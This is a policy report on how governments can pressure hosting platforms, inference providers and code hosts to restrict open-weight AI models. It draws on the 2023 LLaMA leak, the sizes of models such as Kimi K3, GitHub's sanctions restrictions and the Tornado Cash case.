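# Government Pressure on Platforms That Host Open AI Models

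## What hosting platforms do, and the dispute over regulating them

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the trained parameters that turn an input into an output, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning the weights stay on the company's servers and customers use the systems through an app or a paid connection. Most open-weight models reach users through a few hosting platforms, websites where people upload model files for the public to find and download. The largest by far is Hugging Face, an American company with French founders. The chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026.

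Hosting platforms are an obvious target for pressure from a government that wants to limit a model's circulation, because they have offices, staff and the ability to delete files. Policymakers in Washington, for instance, have considered measures that would restrict access to Chinese open models. People disagree about whether such pressure reduces how many models developers release and how many people use them, or only moves the same files to another site.

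### From developer to user

The developer of a closed model can shut off access to it after release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that most of the world lost access to both models, and that one came back only on July 1. A similar letter would not cut off access to an open model that had already been released because, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, neither the company nor a government can take the files back.

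An "open weights" model is less open than an "open source" one. Its developer can publish the parameters, or weights, but keep the training data and code private. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that outsiders then cannot fully audit or improve the model. The distinction matters little for hosting, because platforms store the weights, which are what people need to run a model.

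The developer usually uploads the weight files with a model card, a page that describes the model and how to run it. A visitor finds the model by search or on a list of trending models, downloads it and runs it on a personal computer or a company server. Someone without the hardware can use an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. The provider needs to download the files only once, so its copy keeps working even if the platform later deletes them.

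Other people then change the model and upload the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, sorts these derivative models into four kinds. A finetune is a model that has been trained further. A quantised model stores each parameter with fewer digits, which shrinks the file but causes some loss of quality. An adapter is a small add-on file that changes a base model's output, and a merge combines the parameters of several models. One base model from IBM had 146 documented descendants in the dataset.

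Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese family of models, has far more derivatives, though counts differ. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report of August 2026 that counted 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Part of the gap probably comes from the method of counting. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open language models, traces descent through a tag on each model's page that records its parent, and the tag is accurate only if the uploader enters the right information. An official who ordered the removal of "Qwen and everything made from it" would have the same difficulty identifying derivatives.

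Derivatives are often the versions that people run. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed a new release from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 117,000 downloads. The same page listed a compressed version of that release, from an unrelated research group, with 1.38 million. Download counts are rough, and automated systems inflate some of them, but noise is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. If those two listings were the only ones, deleting DeepSeek's upload would remove the source of about 8% of the downloads.

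### The size of Hugging Face, and why users stay

Announcing the purchase in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) said the platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies used it. The counter on the site showed 3,192,960 models in late October. Hugging Face's autumn report, as summarised by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), lists over 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. It also lists about 2 million new repositories (the folders that hold a model, dataset or application) in the first ten months of 2026. Nvidia's dataset figure is about half the one in the autumn report, but it matches the figure Hugging Face gave for 2025, so it may be out of date.

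Few of those 3 million models are widely used. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A government that wanted to reduce use would therefore need to restrict very few models, at least at first.

Some of Hugging Face's hold on its users comes from software. Programmers commonly load a model by writing its name in a single line of code, which calls a library that contacts Hugging Face's address by default. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a post by the Italian IT company noze, traces this default to one constant in the library's code. A setting called `HF_ENDPOINT` can redirect every request to a mirror, a copy of the platform's files at another address. Users can therefore leave by changing one setting, if they know it exists and have a mirror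 to use.

The mirror is the harder part. noze observes that copying only the weight files leaves behind the model card, with its recommended settings and instructions for particular chips, and the community's compressed versions, which sit in separate repositories under other names. A mirror also needs the version history, because a company can tie its software to one exact revision of a model, and the software could break if that revision is missing at the new address. It needs search as well, which programs now use as well as people. Hugging Face publishes usage figures for coding agents, AI systems that write software and look for models on the site themselves.

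Somebody also has to pay for the traffic. Ai2 (2026), the American non-profit research institute, announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling its storage to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) and lifting the usual limits on download speed. Few volunteers could offer that. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters that anyone unhappy with the company's direction could copy its open-source code and start again. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) treats this threat as a stronger check on the new owner than any promise. That seems to overstate the threat, because a rival that copied the code would still lack Hugging Face's storage, bandwidth and 18 million users.

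Traffic matters more for larger models. According to Hugging Face, the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is about 0.4 gigabytes, small enough for any file-sharing service. The DeepSeek release above has 763 billion parameters, or about 763 gigabytes on the same assumption, and the largest models like this need a well-funded host.

### Where a state can act

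With a closed model, one company usually holds the weights, sets the terms of access and decides on updates. Open weights split these roles among a developer, a repository, the people who fine-tune the model and the firms that build products on it, as dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* points out, so a state that wants to restrict an open model has several possible targets.

| Point of intervention | What the state can do there |
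|---|---|
| Developer | Forbid publication or require a licence for it |
| Hosting platform | Order it to remove files or refuse visitors from some countries, or make it legally responsible for what users upload |
| Inference provider | Bar it from selling access to a named model |
| Payment company | Press it to stop handling money for a platform or provider |
| Network | Order internet carriers to block the platform's address |
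| Buyer | Forbid agencies or firms to use a model, or attach legal risk to its use |
| Chip supplier | Require licences for exports of the hardware that runs large models |

A government that wants to restrict an open model through its developer needs to act before publication. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls can still work afterwards, but only at the right chokepoints. China's government could act before publication, and in July 2026 it was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open weights, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). The United States has no such power over a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it has jurisdiction over American hosts.

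Uren judged it all but certain that the Trump administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. Such a listing names a developer, but much of the worry concerns buyers, because a firm subject to American export rules can break them through the way it deals with a Chinese model, as National Law Review warns.

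### The case for acting on the platform

People who favour pressure on hosts argue that removing a model makes it harder to use, even if copies survive elsewhere. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how these platforms lower the technical barrier for hundreds of thousands of users, who can try a model in the browser or download it with a click. Without that convenience, some of those users would stop, especially those with little technical skill. These less skilled users are the main concern for many harms, such as fake nudes of classmates, because the people who want to make them are rarely engineers.

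Hosts can also make a model harder to use without removing it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a notoriously hateful internet forum. Gorwa and Veale recount that Delangue first proposed to keep it online with more warnings but without the browser demo and one-click deployment, so that less technical visitors would find it harder to use. The staff later blocked access altogether. The company had no content policy for such a case at the time. Gorwa and Veale conclude that platforms could serve as a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point" if they put more resources into it.

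According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Removing a model in its first days could therefore deprive it of much of its audience, even if users got around the removal within a month. By half a year later, most of that interest would have passed.

Companies also give models away partly so that others will build on them. Rai describes a cycle in which more adoption leads to more derivatives, which bring in more users, and notes that observers now treat download and derivative counts as one measure of influence in the rivalry between the United States and China. A developer shut out of the main platform loses much of that benefit and may decide to stop publishing. This is the least tested step in the argument. Alibaba, for example, also distributes Qwen through its own cloud service to business customers in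 Southeast Asia and Africa, so Hugging Face is not its only way to reach users.

### The case that the files just move

Opponents object that copies of open models are hard to control. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how an American ban on Chinese open models would treat a company that already runs one on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe. Exempting any of these cases would leave a way around the ban, and covering them all would require inspecting private computers. Just Security adds that Chinese open models spread in ways far harder to contain than physical supply chains. The Atlantic Council piece recommends that regulators pursue harmful conduct instead of restricting the code.

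The prospect of removal may also lead people to make more copies. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* reports that in November 2026 technology bloggers were urging people to save their favourite models before Hugging Face closed or changed, and were recommending compressed versions to save disk space. Delangue replied that the company was not going away. A government that announced a ban months ahead would give people a stronger reason to save copies.

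Another objection is that driving models off hosting platforms would make them harder for governments to track. Hugging Face publishes download counts, many derivative models there name the models they were built from, and officials can contact the company. *The ATOM Report* could chart the rise of Chinese models because Hugging Face's staff provided monthly download histories for the leading developers. No one could provide such data for a file-sharing network. If most users switched to such networks, officials would lose their best source of information about the models they wanted to control and gain little in return.

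Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and links the growing interest in open models to Washington's restrictions. But the order to Anthropic dates from June 12, so most of that fall came before it. Price, which the article also mentions, is a likelier cause, so the fall does not prove that users switch models in response to restrictions.

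The dispute is more about how users respond to a removal than about whether the files survive. Those who defend removal because it makes models harder to find can accept that every removed model survives somewhere. Their opponents must show that users go and find the copies. An engineer will change one setting and carry on, while a hobbyist who relied on search may give up. A determined attacker will seek out a copy, so even a large average fall in use could leave the most dangerous users unaffected.

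### A measure of the net effect

Three quantities settle how far a removal cuts the use of a model. Let *s* be the platform's share of all use, *r* the share of that use which the platform removes, and *d* displacement, the share of the removed use that continues through another platform or channel (a fresh upload under a new name on the same site counts as another channel). The use removed is then *s* × *r*, and a fraction *d* of it comes back, which leaves

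net fall in use = *s* × *r* × (1 − *d*).

A hypothetical model has 1,000 users, 800 of whom get it from the main platform (*s* = 0.8). The platform removes every copy (*r* = 1), and 60% of those who lose access find the model elsewhere (*d* = 0.6). Of the 800, 480 keep using it and 320 stop, so use falls by 32%. If 90% found it elsewhere, use would fall by 8%. If the platform removed only the copies that account for half of the model's use there (*r* = 0.5) and *d* stayed at 0.6, use would fall by 16%. The fall can never exceed *s*, however thorough the removal.

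None of the three is easy to measure. Measuring *s* requires knowing a model's total use across all channels, and the published totals are poor. National Law Review wrote in mid-2026 that Qwen had passed one billion downloads, and in August Alibaba claimed more than three billion in six months. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since an inference provider may download a model once and serve thousands of customers. The value of *r* depends on whether the platform finds the derivatives. The value of *d* is hard to measure because the places people move to seldom publish counts, and it probably rises over time as mirrors appear and more people hear about them.

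The formula leaves out models that developers never release because they expect trouble. Nobody can use these models, but the calculation shows no fall in use because nothing was removed. The 2 million new repositories of 2026 don't show that developers feel free to publish. Half of all downloads go to 200 models, so a small number of laboratories make the decisions that matter, and a company that shelves a release over legal concerns has little reason to announce it.

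The other is how much harm displaced users do in the place they move to. Suppose each user of the model does one unit of harm on the main platform and *h* units in the new place, where nobody moderates uploads or attaches warnings. Before the removal, the 800 users did 800 units of harm. Afterwards, the remaining 480 do 480 × *h*, which is less than 800 only if *h* is below about 1.67. In general, harm falls only when *h* is smaller than 1/*d*. At 60% displacement, a new place that is twice as harmful per user would therefore increase total harm, even though 40% of the 800 users had stopped using the model.

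## The LLaMA leak of 2023: spreading weights without a platform

In early 2023, someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. The leak was the first big test of whether anyone can recall a model's weights. No government ordered a removal, but Meta tried to contain the leak itself using American copyright law.

### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta said in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the models, but according to SiliconANGLE (2023), the licence allowed only research and Meta decided case by case who got access. Part of the models' appeal was their small size. Willison (2023), in *Introducing LLaMA*, quoted the developers' claim that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU, the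 kind of chip that runs most AI models.

Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous forum 4chan on March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes a user who had the smallest version running a day later in about 22 GB of GPU memory, roughly what a top gaming card had at the time.

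The leaked package also included, by mistake, a download script with the personal link Meta had sent the leaker, and the link still worked. Shawn Presser, a researcher who posts as shawwn, used it to build *llama-dl*, a tool that fetched all four model sizes, 235 GB in total, in 19 minutes. The torrent, running at about 11 MB per second, would have taken six hours. Meta soon closed the link. Presser noted the closure at 2:43 one morning, and by 3:58 he had restored access by copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service and pointing his tool there. Downloads were slower than before but still three times as fast as the torrent.

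### How a torrent spreads a file

BitTorrent, the system behind torrents, needs no central copy. The first person to share a file runs a program that cuts it into small pieces and gives each piece a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the piece changes. The program then computes another hash from the description of the whole package. This hash goes into a magnet link, a line of text short enough to paste into a chat message.

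When someone opens the link, their program gets the addresses of other people who have pieces of the file, either from a tracker (a server that lists participants) or from the participants' computers. The program downloads different pieces from different people, checks each against its fingerprint, and starts uploading finished pieces to others before the whole file has arrived. People who keep sharing the complete file are called seeders.

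This leaves a government or copyright owner with no single host to go after. If the tracker shuts down, participants can still find each other. If a forum deletes the link, someone can post it elsewhere. Each seeder is a separate target, possibly in another country, and stopping one leaves the rest. Seeders aren't anonymous, though, since other participants can see their internet addresses, and copyright owners have sued people they traced that way. A torrent can also become unavailable if the last people with a complete copy go offline.

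The fingerprints also help users check whether a copy from a stranger is genuine. Presser tested his download by opening the torrent's magnet link with his files already in place. The program began seeding immediately, which meant every piece matched. A platform's reputation matters less when users can check files this way, although a match proves only that the copy is identical to the one in the torrent.

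### Copyright notices and a letter from the Senate

On March 20, a company acting for Meta wrote to GitHub, the American code-hosting site where Presser had published his tool. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) lists only Presser's repository but claims that most of its forks (copies made by other users) also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

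GitHub had a strong reason to comply. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a host that follows the notice procedure isn't liable for its users' infringement, as GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains. An uploader can object, and GitHub promises in its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* to restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues. So much of the pressure on GitHub came from an American statute, without any official getting involved. It helped Meta that GitHub and Hugging Face, which received a similar request, were both American companies. In *Report*, a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, announced an investigation of the page Meta had complained about and asked both sides to argue their case in public.

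The 403 repositories were a strange target, because Presser's repository contained only a page of instructions and a short script. The weights were on Cloudflare's servers and in the torrent. Deleting the instructions probably stopped some people from following them, but the torrent had already been circulating for 17 days.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company "should have known" the model would spread (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used, whether it had sent takedown notices, and whether it had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead. The letter did not order Meta to do anything. According to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak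 is a threat*, Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. The article also quotes experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. If the letter was meant to discourage further releases, it failed with Meta, which in July released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.

### What stayed available

LLaMA eventually returned to the kind of platform that Meta had asked to remove it. Hugging Face's *huggyllama/llama-7b*, an unofficial copy of the smallest model, had 193,615 downloads in a month in early 2025, and its page listed 590 adapters built on it. A June 2026 copy of the page shows 189,033 monthly downloads. The uploader asks that only people approved by Meta use the files. Meta may have tolerated the upload because the company had since released better models for free.

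The largest version, *huggyllama/llama-65b*, had 1,972 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, about 1% of the figure for the small one. Age and quality should affect both models similarly, so the most likely explanation is that few people have the hardware for the larger one.

Other developers used torrents on purpose. In September 2023 the French start-up Mistral AI announced its first model by posting a magnet link on Twitter, and in December it did the same with a larger one, Mixtral 8x7B. It also put both on Hugging Face, where most users would find them easier to download. Because the torrents were available too, neither Mistral nor any host could withdraw the models afterwards.

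A DMCA notice has to come from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner, and Mistral wanted people to copy its models. A government that objects to a voluntary release like Mistral's therefore needs some other legal power over the host.

### A file of 1.56 terabytes

LLaMA was small by today's standards. Its largest version has about 65 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, and the published files total 130.6 GB. A 1 Gbit/s connection running at full speed can download them in about 17 minutes.

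Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, 2026, when officials in Washington were already discussing restrictions on Chinese models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the precision as MXFP4, a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, per parameter. That suggests a file of 1.4 TB and a download of just over three hours.

The real file is bigger. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives 1.56 TB, and the cloud company Hyperstack (2026) measured 1,560.94 GB across 96 files. Part of the difference comes from MXFP4, which adds an eight-bit scale for every 32 parameters, raising the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the total to about 1.49 TB. Some layers also stay at 16 bits, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K3*. If those layers account for the remaining 0.07 TB, they hold roughly 50 billion parameters, under 2%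 of the model. The download takes about three and a half hours at 1 Gbit/s, or a day and a half on a 100 Mbit/s home line.

A thousand downloads would move 1.56 petabytes. Serving them all within one day would need about 145 Gbit/s of continuous upload, and spreading them over 30 days would need about 5 Gbit/s. That would be expensive for one volunteer, but a torrent shares the upload among many. Fifty seeders with 1 Gbit/s each could deliver all thousand copies in about three days, even if the downloaders uploaded nothing. A few dozen willing universities or companies could therefore distribute the largest models without a well-funded host, but a model that interests nobody with a fast connection could still disappear.

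### Few people can run it

Using the file is much harder than copying it. Kimi K3 activates only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), but the next token may need a different set, so a fast system has to keep all the parameters in memory. It also needs memory for the text being processed.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 can "barely fit" in one Nvidia DGX B300. That is a server with eight GPUs and about 2.3 TB of GPU memory. On the slightly older B200 chips it takes at least 16. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, suggests planning for about 2 TB and adds that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving the public. A gaming card with 32 GB holds about a fiftieth of the weights.

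Renting hardware opens this to more people. The day after the release, Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour on 32 older H100 chips, which were not on the list of supported hardware. A month of continuous use at that rate would cost about $46,000. Hyperstack sells access to such machines, so it had an interest in showing that this works, but the result means that a criminal group with a modest budget could run the model without owning any hardware. The group would still need a cloud company willing to take its money, and governments can pressure cloud companies too.

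### Pressing inference providers instead

Most people who want K3 will therefore use it through an inference provider. According to Willison, OpenRouter offered it from seven providers on release day. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how one company served the model from the first day, partly on Amazon's machines and without a partnership with Moonshot.

Suppose a very large model has 1,000 users, 900 of whom buy access from providers while 100 run it themselves. If Hugging Face deletes the file a week after release, all 1,000 can keep using existing copies, and only newcomers who want their own are affected. If the government instead bars domestic providers that serve 600 of the users, and half of those users switch to a foreign provider while the rest stop, use falls by 30%. Providers are also easier to find than seeders because they have customers, bank accounts and expensive machines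 in known buildings.

Moonshot's licence makes the biggest companies that sell access to models even easier to find. If such a company's group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, it must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A government could forbid its own companies from signing.

The weak point is the assumption that only half the customers would go abroad. Switching providers can be as simple as changing an address and a password, and Moonshot sells access itself. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that individuals can get around a block with a VPN, which hides their location, though payment restrictions still work. Companies with confidential data have more reason not to go abroad, since a foreign provider would see everything they sent. Some of them would stop using the model, and others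 would run it privately on rented machines.

Chip makers also have a stake in this. Both Nvidia and AMD hardware could run K3 at launch, so the two companies earn money from their chips whether a provider or a private company serves the model. They lose sales only if customers stop using K3 or move to a provider that uses other chips.

### Smaller and compressed versions

Most people may not need the full K3 model, and volunteers have already compressed it further. But one attempt, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, would still take about 875 GB at 2.5 bits per parameter, well beyond a home computer's GPU. Yotta Labs thinks there is little left to gain because Moonshot trained the model to work at four bits. One user on Hugging Face's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* wondered about using a workstation with 1 TB of ordinary memory and two GPUs. The compressed file might fit, but ordinary memory is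 much slower than GPU memory, and the user gave no test results.

The stronger reply is that smaller models can also be useful. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), a Korean model with 250 billion parameters essentially matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, on a test of Korean office work. The developers chose that test because they had built the model for such work, so the result is little evidence of how it performs on other tasks. Models that fit on a laptop are useful too. In November 2026, Willison was running a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen on his.

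The table compares these models, counting only the memory for the weights. The last three sizes are calculated from the number of parameters.

| Model | Size | Download at 1 Gbit/s | 80 GB GPUs to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, 16 bits | 131 GB | 17 minutes | 2 |
| Kimi K3, as published | 1,561 GB | 3.5 hours | 20 |
| Kimi K3, 2.5 bits | 875 GB | 1.9 hours | 11 |
| Solar Open 2, 4 bits | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 2 |
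| Qwen 27B, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1 |

Solar Open 2, quantized to four bits, would be about the size of the largest file in the 2023 leak. If developers keep fitting more ability into smaller models, pressure on inference providers would delay wide access to a given capability only until a smaller model has it. Some harms would not be delayed, because the image generators people use to make fake nudes already run on a gaming card, and anyone who has the file can use it without a provider.

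## GitHub under American sanctions

GitHub, which removed the LLaMA download tool at Meta's request, belongs to Microsoft and is the most widely used site for hosting software. As an American company, it must also follow American sanctions. The US Treasury can bar dealings with everyone in a country or with one named project, and unlike a copyright holder, it doesn't have to complain about a particular file. GitHub restricted users in several sanctioned places in 2019, and in 2022 it took down the code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency tool the Treasury had sanctioned.

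### Cutting off users by location

In late July 2019, GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts in countries facing U.S. sanctions* also lists Cuba and North Korea. Developers in these places lost access to private repositories (visible only to people they choose), paid accounts and GitHub's marketplace for add-on tools, but kept access to public repositories. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) explains that any company doing business in the United States must obey the sanctions, and that some companies block whole countries.

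GitHub uses internet addresses, payment history and other evidence, but not nationality, to determine where users are, and it makes mistakes. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, from IASGE, a project on preserving scholars' code, describes a software engineer whose account was restricted even though he lived and worked in Finland. Users who only visited Iran, Syria or Crimea could also lose access until they left, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access*.

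GitHub did not warn users beforehand because, according to Nat Friedman, then its chief executive, the company understood the law to prohibit it. Users also could not download their private code, and one doctoral student asked GitHub on Twitter for the code behind a dissertation. Within days, GitHub let owners regain access to a private repository if they made it public, but the change was permanent and gave everyone else access too.

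GitLab, a rival site subject to the same law, learned of the restrictions from Google when it was moving its service to Google's cloud. It told users in the affected places to download their code before the move. IASGE asks which law stopped GitHub from doing the same. GitLab's experience shows that a host can run into sanctions through the company that rents it servers.

GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (January 2021) announced that, after more than two years of work, the company had obtained a US government licence to offer all its services, free and paid, in Iran. Few smaller hosts have the resources for that. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) urged companies to spend legal resources on applying for such licences, and asked the government to simplify the applications. Despite GitHub's licence,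 Iranians may be unable to buy paid accounts, because the outside firms that process its payments can refuse money from Iran.

GitHub's policy now differs from place to place:

| Place | What GitHub offers now |
|---|---|
| Iran | All services, under the 2021 licence |
| Cuba | Free and paid services, generally |
| Syria | Private and paid services again, since Washington eased its sanctions |
| Crimea | Mainly free public repositories, for personal communication |
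| North Korea | Nothing |

### What the developers did

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) covers the yearly activity of 156,493 users in eight countries and regions. It focuses on 5,743 Iranians who had joined by 2019. About 34% of these users stopped contributing during the restrictions, and almost 96% of those who stopped came back afterwards.

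The return rate is too high because the researchers excluded everyone who was inactive in 2022, so the sample could not include a developer who left in 2019 and never came back. If there were 1,000 such developers, counting them would mean that 44% had stopped and only 63% of those had returned.

Fan and colleagues also say that the 3,748 Iranians who stayed active had found a way around the sanctions. Many probably didn't need one, because public repositories stayed open and a single contribution was enough to count as active. The comparison between countries is also largely inconclusive. Growth in activity slowed in Crimea, Cuba and Syria in 2019 while it sped up in Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong, where GitHub had imposed no restrictions. This fits the timing of the restrictions, but the Crimean sample had only 200 people, and their average growth rose from 3% in 2019 to 625% in 2020,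 when the restrictions were still in force.

No one seems to have measured where the private code went. IASGE listed free programs for running a code-hosting site on a rented server, including one, Gogs, small enough for a Raspberry Pi. Anyone with a copy of a project on their own computer can move it easily, because Git, the version-control system GitHub uses, normally gives each contributor the project's full history. China's government backed a domestic site, Gitee, as an alternative to GitHub in 2020, but there seem to be no figures on Iranians or Cubans moving there.

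### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. People deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and keep a secret password. Later they use the password to withdraw the same amount to a new address, and outsiders can't easily tell which deposit the money came from. Programs stored on a blockchain, called smart contracts, handle the deposits and withdrawals automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts.

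On August 8, 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash to its list of people and organisations Americans may not deal with. According to *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the Treasury alleged that the mixer had helped launder over $7 billion since 2019. North Korean hackers were among its users. The listing covered a website and 37 smart contracts but named no developers. EFF, an American digital rights group, complained that "Tornado Cash" could mean the website, the project, the running program or its source code.

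GitHub took down the source code and the main developers' accounts. Within days, Dutch authorities arrested one of the developers. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in his teaching, then posted a copy on GitHub, with EFF representing him.

The Treasury clarified on September 13 that Americans could copy the code, post it online and teach with it, so long as they did not make a prohibited transaction, according to Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*. GitHub restored the original on September 22, but people could only read the files and the developers could not work on them there, according to The Block's *GitHub restores Tornado Cash's code in 'read-only' mode*. EFF's *Update Tornado Cash* (2023) objects that the guidance did not address further development, so a programmer who reused the code in another mixer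 still could not tell whether that was a crime.

GitHub had therefore removed the code for about six weeks under an order that the Treasury later said did not forbid hosting it. The removal was reasonable from a lawyer's point of view, because wrongly keeping a file online risks a penalty, while wrongly deleting it mostly risks complaints. A vague order against an AI model would give Hugging Face the same reason to delete too much.

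### Why use of the mixer collapsed

Cristodaro and colleagues tracked deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains. Within a month of the listing, activity on each had fallen by more than 90%. An earlier study, *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022), estimated that daily deposits fell by about 83%.

GitHub's removal of the code can explain little of this decline in use. The smart contracts ran on the blockchains whether or not their source code was on a website, and use did not recover when GitHub restored the code. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the mixer, which is a much stronger measure than removing a file. Ethermine, which had processed more of the mixer's transactions than any other miner, also stopped accepting them.

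A mixer also needs many users to hide whose money is whose. If only one person deposits 100 ether, anyone can see whose money comes out, so each user who leaves makes the mixer less private for the rest. A language model works just as well if everyone else deletes it, so similar sanctions would probably reduce a model's use by less than 90%.

Sanctions drove off most of the mixer's users, but 487 addresses still deposited about $62.6 million between August 9 and October 1, an average of roughly $128,500 each. Their owners may have been criminals, foreigners or Americans ignoring the rules.

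It isn't clear how many of the others moved elsewhere. Cristodaro and colleagues counted only the official contracts, so a user who switched to a clone would look like one who had quit. The 2022 study found only a tiny increase at a smaller rival, Typhoon Network. Neither study measured work on the code, the activity that GitHub's removal was most likely to affect.

### The court ruling and the delisting

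Six users of the mixer sued the Treasury, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on November 26, 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett (2024), writing for the court in *Van Loon v. TREA*, held that smart contracts nobody can own, control or change are not property, so OFAC had exceeded its powers. He suggested that Congress could update the law.

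The court did not decide the case on free speech grounds. Fortune's *Crypto gets censored* (2022) reported that legal experts had doubted that argument would work. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes that the court also left open whether the Treasury could list Tornado Cash as an organisation. The ruling would therefore be little help to a hosting platform. A model's page is unlike a contract that no one can control, because both the uploader and the platform can change or delete it. A torrent is more like such a contract, but someone may still own the copyright in the files.

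The U.S. Department of the Treasury told a Texas court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025. One developer, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a partial recovery in their summary, but their weekly counts show no rebound by June. Three months is a short time to judge by, but users had stayed away for two and a half years, and the delisting had not brought back the large number of users that the mixer needs.

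### Why published files escape export control

Sanctions restrict dealings with people, organisations and places, while the Commerce Department's export controls restrict goods, software and technology. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software and technology from export controls once the public can get them and freely pass them on. Posting a file on an open website is enough, as SLAC's *Publicly Available* explains. Most open-weight models fit this description, but LLaMA did not fit it well in February 2023, because Meta chose who could have the weights.

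The exception covers the file but not every service a host provides to its users. It would not have protected the private repositories of users in Iran, because their contents were unpublished and the sanctions applied to the service itself.

According to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, some encryption software also remains outside the exception. This restriction goes back to the 1990s, when the government treated encryption programs as weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish one and learned that he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, with EFF's help. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed that source code is speech, and found "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French. An appeals court reached a similar view in *Junger v. Daley*. In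 2000 the government began letting people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

The general exception for published material is older than Bernstein's case. The case helped bring encryption code closer to the same treatment and gave opponents of any narrower rule a constitutional argument.

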